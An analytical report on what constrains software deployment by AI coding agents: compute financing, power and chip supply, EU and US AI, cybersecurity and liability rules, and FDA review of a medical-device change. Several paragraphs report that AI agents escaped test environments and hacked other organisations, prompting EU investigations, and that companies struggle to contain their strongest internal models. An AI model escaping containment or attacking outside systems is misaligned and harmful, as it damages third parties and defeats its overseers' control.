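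Even a young AI company can borrow tens of billions of dollars if a stronger company guarantees the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that finances Anthropic's computing power. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

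Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part, worth $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only part of it, because the guaranteed lenders also have the right to be repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google backs the rent. Developers that already had grid connections, permits and equipment supplied the sites, so construction could proceed in several places at once. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom and Google could lose sales and have to cover their customers' debts at the same time.

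Companies that rent out chips are less able to absorb setbacks. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net loss, and its chief executive said it would not pursue expansion at all costs. Fakti.bg also reports that the net debt of its rival IREN rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. If rents keep falling as they did in November, these companies will earn less from new contracts while their interest payments stay the same.

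The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt can cost $50 billion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out computing power and need outside money to expand, so capital may well be the main limit for them. Anthropic's experience suggests that the leading AI companies can raise enough money for now, at least while their suppliers share the risk.

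### What would soften a shortage

More efficient chips reduce the need for new power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. That is about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt has risen by roughly 40% a year. If cloud companies' secured power doubles in 2027 and efficiency keeps improving at this rate, that power could support about 2.9 times as much computing. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales would require less than that, so on these figures chips would run short before power does.

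Data centres can also use less power when the grid is under strain. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new users cut back for 0.25% of the time they would otherwise run at full power. A data centre that halved its use for 50 hours a year would lose about 0.3% of its output. During those hours it could pause training or research and keep serving customers. The estimate ignores limits on local power lines, so it doesn't mean a site could connect anywhere.

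Building data centres in other places helps too. Agents can run far from their users, because a developer who waits ten minutes for an agent won't notice an extra tenth of a second on each request. But some banks and governments require their data to stay in one country, and new sites far from the grid still need the same scarce chips and memory.

If all new computing capacity nevertheless arrived six months late, companies would have only 62% of what they had planned, because the world's total has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If coding was due to get 20% of the planned total, and companies buying capacity for coding outbid all others, coding would lose nothing and other uses would get about half of what was planned for them. If coding was due to get half, protecting it would mean cutting other uses by three quarters, which is much less likely. Coding's planned share is probably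 closer to 20% than to half, because research, advertising and social media use so much of the supply.

Coding companies would still pay more. Based on the gain measured at Microsoft, agents are worth up to about $196 a day for a typical developer. If token prices doubled, a developer who now uses $60 of tokens a day would keep using as many at $120, but one who uses $150 would have to cut back. Managers would probably first stop running several agents on the same task. Even at the slowest rate Epoch AI found, the cost of a given level of performance falls to about a third in six months, so a team willing to use a previous-generation model could pay less per task despite the shortage.

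## Whether laws and safety rules slow deployment

A company with good agents and enough computing power may still have to meet legal or safety requirements before it can release the software its agents write. So far, these rules explain little of the gap between code and releases. The main new European laws don't fully apply yet or have only just begun to, and Demirer and colleagues found the same gap in public GitHub projects, many of which are exempt from these laws. But industry-specific rules do slow the release of software that can injure people, and in 2026 AI companies' own safety limits delayed some of the strongest models.

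| European rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Commission can enforce duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 |
| Software makers must report exploited security flaws | 11 September 2026 |
| New liability rules for defective software | 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems that stand alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Remaining security duties for software makers | 11 December 2027 |
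| High-risk AI systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### European rules on AI models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, including those behind coding agents. Companies developing the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, assess the models' systemic risks and reduce them, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains.

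The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Losing access to a model would affect software companies more than a fine on its maker, although most could switch to another agent.

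The AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems depend on what the finished software does. An AI system that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if people wrote all of its code. A shop that builds its invoice page with Claude Code gets no new duties under the Act just because an agent wrote the page.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules for high-risk AI systems, many of which were due to start that August. The new dates should give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards before the rules apply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Some companies may have begun preparing early, but the rules did not legally bind their releases in 2026.

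The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns how companies contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. During the summer, both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Until then, the Commission had only requested information. It received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

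Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested, because it exempts some research. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but considers them applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, AI companies will have a strong reason to contain their tests better, which could slow the development of each new model. There is no sign yet that the inquiry has delayed a release.

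### The American position

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced models. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to an article in Reason, so it could affect coding agents well short of superintelligence.

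California and New York have passed their own AI safety laws, but these probably add little delay because neither requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and generally to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, in December 2025. That month, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

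### Security rules for software products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and hardware, including free products, that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. It places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. This definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so a company can't pass its duties on to the maker of its coding agent.

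From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before release, document how it has dealt with them, and release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products, but makers of security-sensitive software such as password managers and operating systems will face stricter procedures.

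Whether the Act covers a feature can depend on how the feature is offered. The Act doesn't cover the online shop's invoice download if it is available only on an ordinary website. If the shop also has a phone app with a download button, the Act probably covers the app and the part of the shop's service that supplies the invoices, because the button wouldn't work without that part.

The rules on changes to existing products matter most for companies that use agents, because agents make it easy to change software often. The Act treats an update as a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. A new input field could qualify, because attackers might use it to get into the program. A new language or icon normally would not, and neither would a security fix that leaves the program's purpose unchanged. Products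 already on sale before 11 December 2027 must meet the full requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

Someone therefore has to sort the updates. If a team ships 16 features a week and a person spends half an hour on each, sorting takes eight hours a week, or about a fifth of one employee's time. An agent could prepare the assessment, but the company remains responsible for it. Substantial changes take more work because the company has to assess the product again.

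The Commission published guidance on such questions in July 2026. It is more than 80 pages long and isn't binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), though national authorities will probably follow it. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, an industry coalition welcomed the guidance because it makes routine security fixes less likely to cause disproportionate extra work. The Act also lets companies release unfinished versions for testing, so teams can still show users an agent's work early.

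The reporting duties already apply. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These duties also cover old products, although Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that companies don't have to search them for problems.

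These deadlines slow releases very little. A company has to report only the flaws that attackers have used, so it doesn't have to file 200 reports when its agent finds 200 flaws in an old program. But once the other duties apply, the company won't be able to ignore the flaws its agent has found.

### Who pays when AI-written code does harm

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it online. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. National governments must write it into their own law by then.

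Under the directive, a software developer counts as the manufacturer, and nothing in the text suggests that this changes when an agent writes the code. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so if a product calls an AI model while it runs, the model's provider might have to pay too. A coding agent that only helped write the product is harder to treat as a component, because it doesn't become part of the product. Injured people will therefore normally sue the company that sold the software. The contract between that company and the agent's maker will probably determine whether the company can recover any money. No court has decided such a case yet.

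Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect came from their own update or from the lack of a necessary security update. Each release that an agent prepares can therefore create new liability, as can failing to release a necessary security fix.

A company gains no legal advantage from not understanding its own code. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. They can also relax the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove. Good records of tests, reviews and what the AI agents did will therefore become more valuable.

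Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Better agents may weaken this defence, because a company will struggle to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a cheap model can find it in an hour.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses. Companies can't claim at all. If the invoice page showed one customer's bills to another, the customer whose bills were exposed would have to rely on data protection law or the contract. So the new liability is small for most business software but could be large for cars, medical devices and household appliances.

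### One change to an infusion pump

Industry-specific rules can delay software much more. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products because they have their own safety laws.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose an AI agent writes a change that makes the pump require confirmation when a nurse enters a rate ten times the previous one. Engineers first classify the software under the international standard IEC 62304. Software is in class A if a failure can't injure anyone, class B if one could cause a minor injury, and class C if one could kill or seriously injure someone. The pump's dosing software is in class C, which requires the most documentation and testing.

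An agent can list ways the change might go wrong, such as delaying an urgent dose. Clinicians and engineers then decide which risks are acceptable. Each remaining hazard needs a requirement that addresses it, code that meets the requirement and a test that checks the code. Tracking these links, known as traceability, is tedious for people but well suited to agents.

Automated tests can check whether the warning appears at the right time, but not whether tired nurses will dismiss it without reading it, so the company has to try the change with nurses. Under ISO 13485, the main quality standard for medical devices, it must also review and approve the change before putting it into use.

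In the United States, the company may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the agency's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made only to improve security usually needs no new application, but one that adds a safeguard against serious harm usually does. This change would therefore probably need an application. The FDA aims to decide ordinary applications of this type within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. For some changes to a company's own device, the target is 30 days.

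The table combines the 90-day target with assumed times for the company's own work.

| Step | Who does it | Days without agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the change and judge its risks | Engineers and clinicians | 5 | 4 |
| Write the code | Agent | 10 | 1 |
| Link hazards, code and tests | Agent, with a person checking | 5 | 1 |
| Test the software and the pump | Automatic tests and engineers | 10 | 5 |
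| Try the change with nurses | Nurses and engineers | 10 | 10 |
| Review and approve | Responsible staff | 5 | 5 |
| Official review | FDA staff | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 135 | 116 |

Agents make the company's own work 1.7 times as fast, but the whole change, including the review, only 1.16 times as fast. If the review took 30 days, the whole change would be 1.34 times as fast.

A company can avoid repeated reviews by agreeing on future changes with the FDA in advance. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned changes and how the company will test them. If its plan covered adjustments to the warning threshold, the pump maker could make them without a new application. Agents would save much more time on changes like these than on changes that need one.

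Aviation and banking rules also require independent checks. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. A tool can do some of this work, but its makers or users must first show that it is reliable enough. That would be hard for a language model that can give different answers to the same question. EU banks must record, test and approve changes to their systems, and the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or make it. Regulators do not approve each release, so a bank that organises its approvals well can still release software quickly.

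There don't seem to be good figures comparing the use of coding agents in regulated and unregulated industries. The lower use of AI for critical services in Sonar's survey fits the idea that rules discourage use, but developers would probably be more careful with critical software even if no law required it.

### Models that developers hold back

AI companies have also limited access to models without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them in practice.

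On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most developers therefore waited about two months for such a model. If the length of tasks agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a user who is two months behind has an agent that can handle tasks about two thirds as long as the newest agents can. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring, so it might have had to ration such a large model anyway.

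The next delay could be longer. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

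This is the best evidence that safety concerns, rather than human review or chips, may soon limit which agents software companies can use. But it comes mostly from unnamed employees and doesn't show how much better the withheld models are at ordinary software work. Software companies would lose most if a withheld model could reliably do the checking that people now do.

If AI companies keep their best models for internal use, as some staff have discussed, their own software could improve much faster than everyone else's. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge the pace of AI progress from public products.

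### When a delay is worth it

Critics of strict rules can point out that delay may also do harm. Suppose the pump's new warning would prevent two serious injuries a month. A 90-day review would then allow about six injuries that the warning could have prevented. If a bad fault in such a change would injure 500 patients, the review prevents more injuries than it allows only if it stops a fault of that kind in more than 1.2% of changes. For minor corrections to a well-tested pump, the rate may be lower, in which case a uniform 90-day review would do more harm than good. This supports sorting changes by risk, which the FDA already does to some extent.

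Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. A start-up with five developers needs much the same risk assessment as a company with 5,000. The Cyber Resilience Act makes only modest allowances for this, such as not fining small firms that miss the 24-hour deadline.

The case for rules rests on failures that careful checking could have prevented. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its manufacturer had removed the physical safety devices used on earlier models and relied on software that contained errors. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. A trial release to a few would probably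 have revealed the fault within minutes.

Official approval doesn't guarantee safety. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The regulators had delegated much of the checking to Boeing and didn't fully understand how the software worked. If AI agents greatly increase the amount of code companies submit, regulators with the same number of staff may understand even less of it. They may then need their own agents, or rules requiring companies to supply proofs and test results that a machine can check.

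Clear rules might even speed up adoption, since legal uncertainty is a common reason European firms decide against AI. The European Union argues in the liability directive that updating the old law should encourage companies to adopt new technologies, including AI. A hospital may be more willing to buy AI-written software if it knows that injured patients can claim against the manufacturer.

The argument is plausible but untested, since the directive has not yet taken effect. The directive also leaves out the losses that worry many business customers most, such as a day without sales after a faulty update, so these customers will still have to negotiate responsibility in their contracts. Insurance should provide an early test. If insurers learn to price the risk of AI-written code and cover it cheaply, clear liability will probably help adoption. If they exclude it, software companies may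 keep having people review code that agents could already check.
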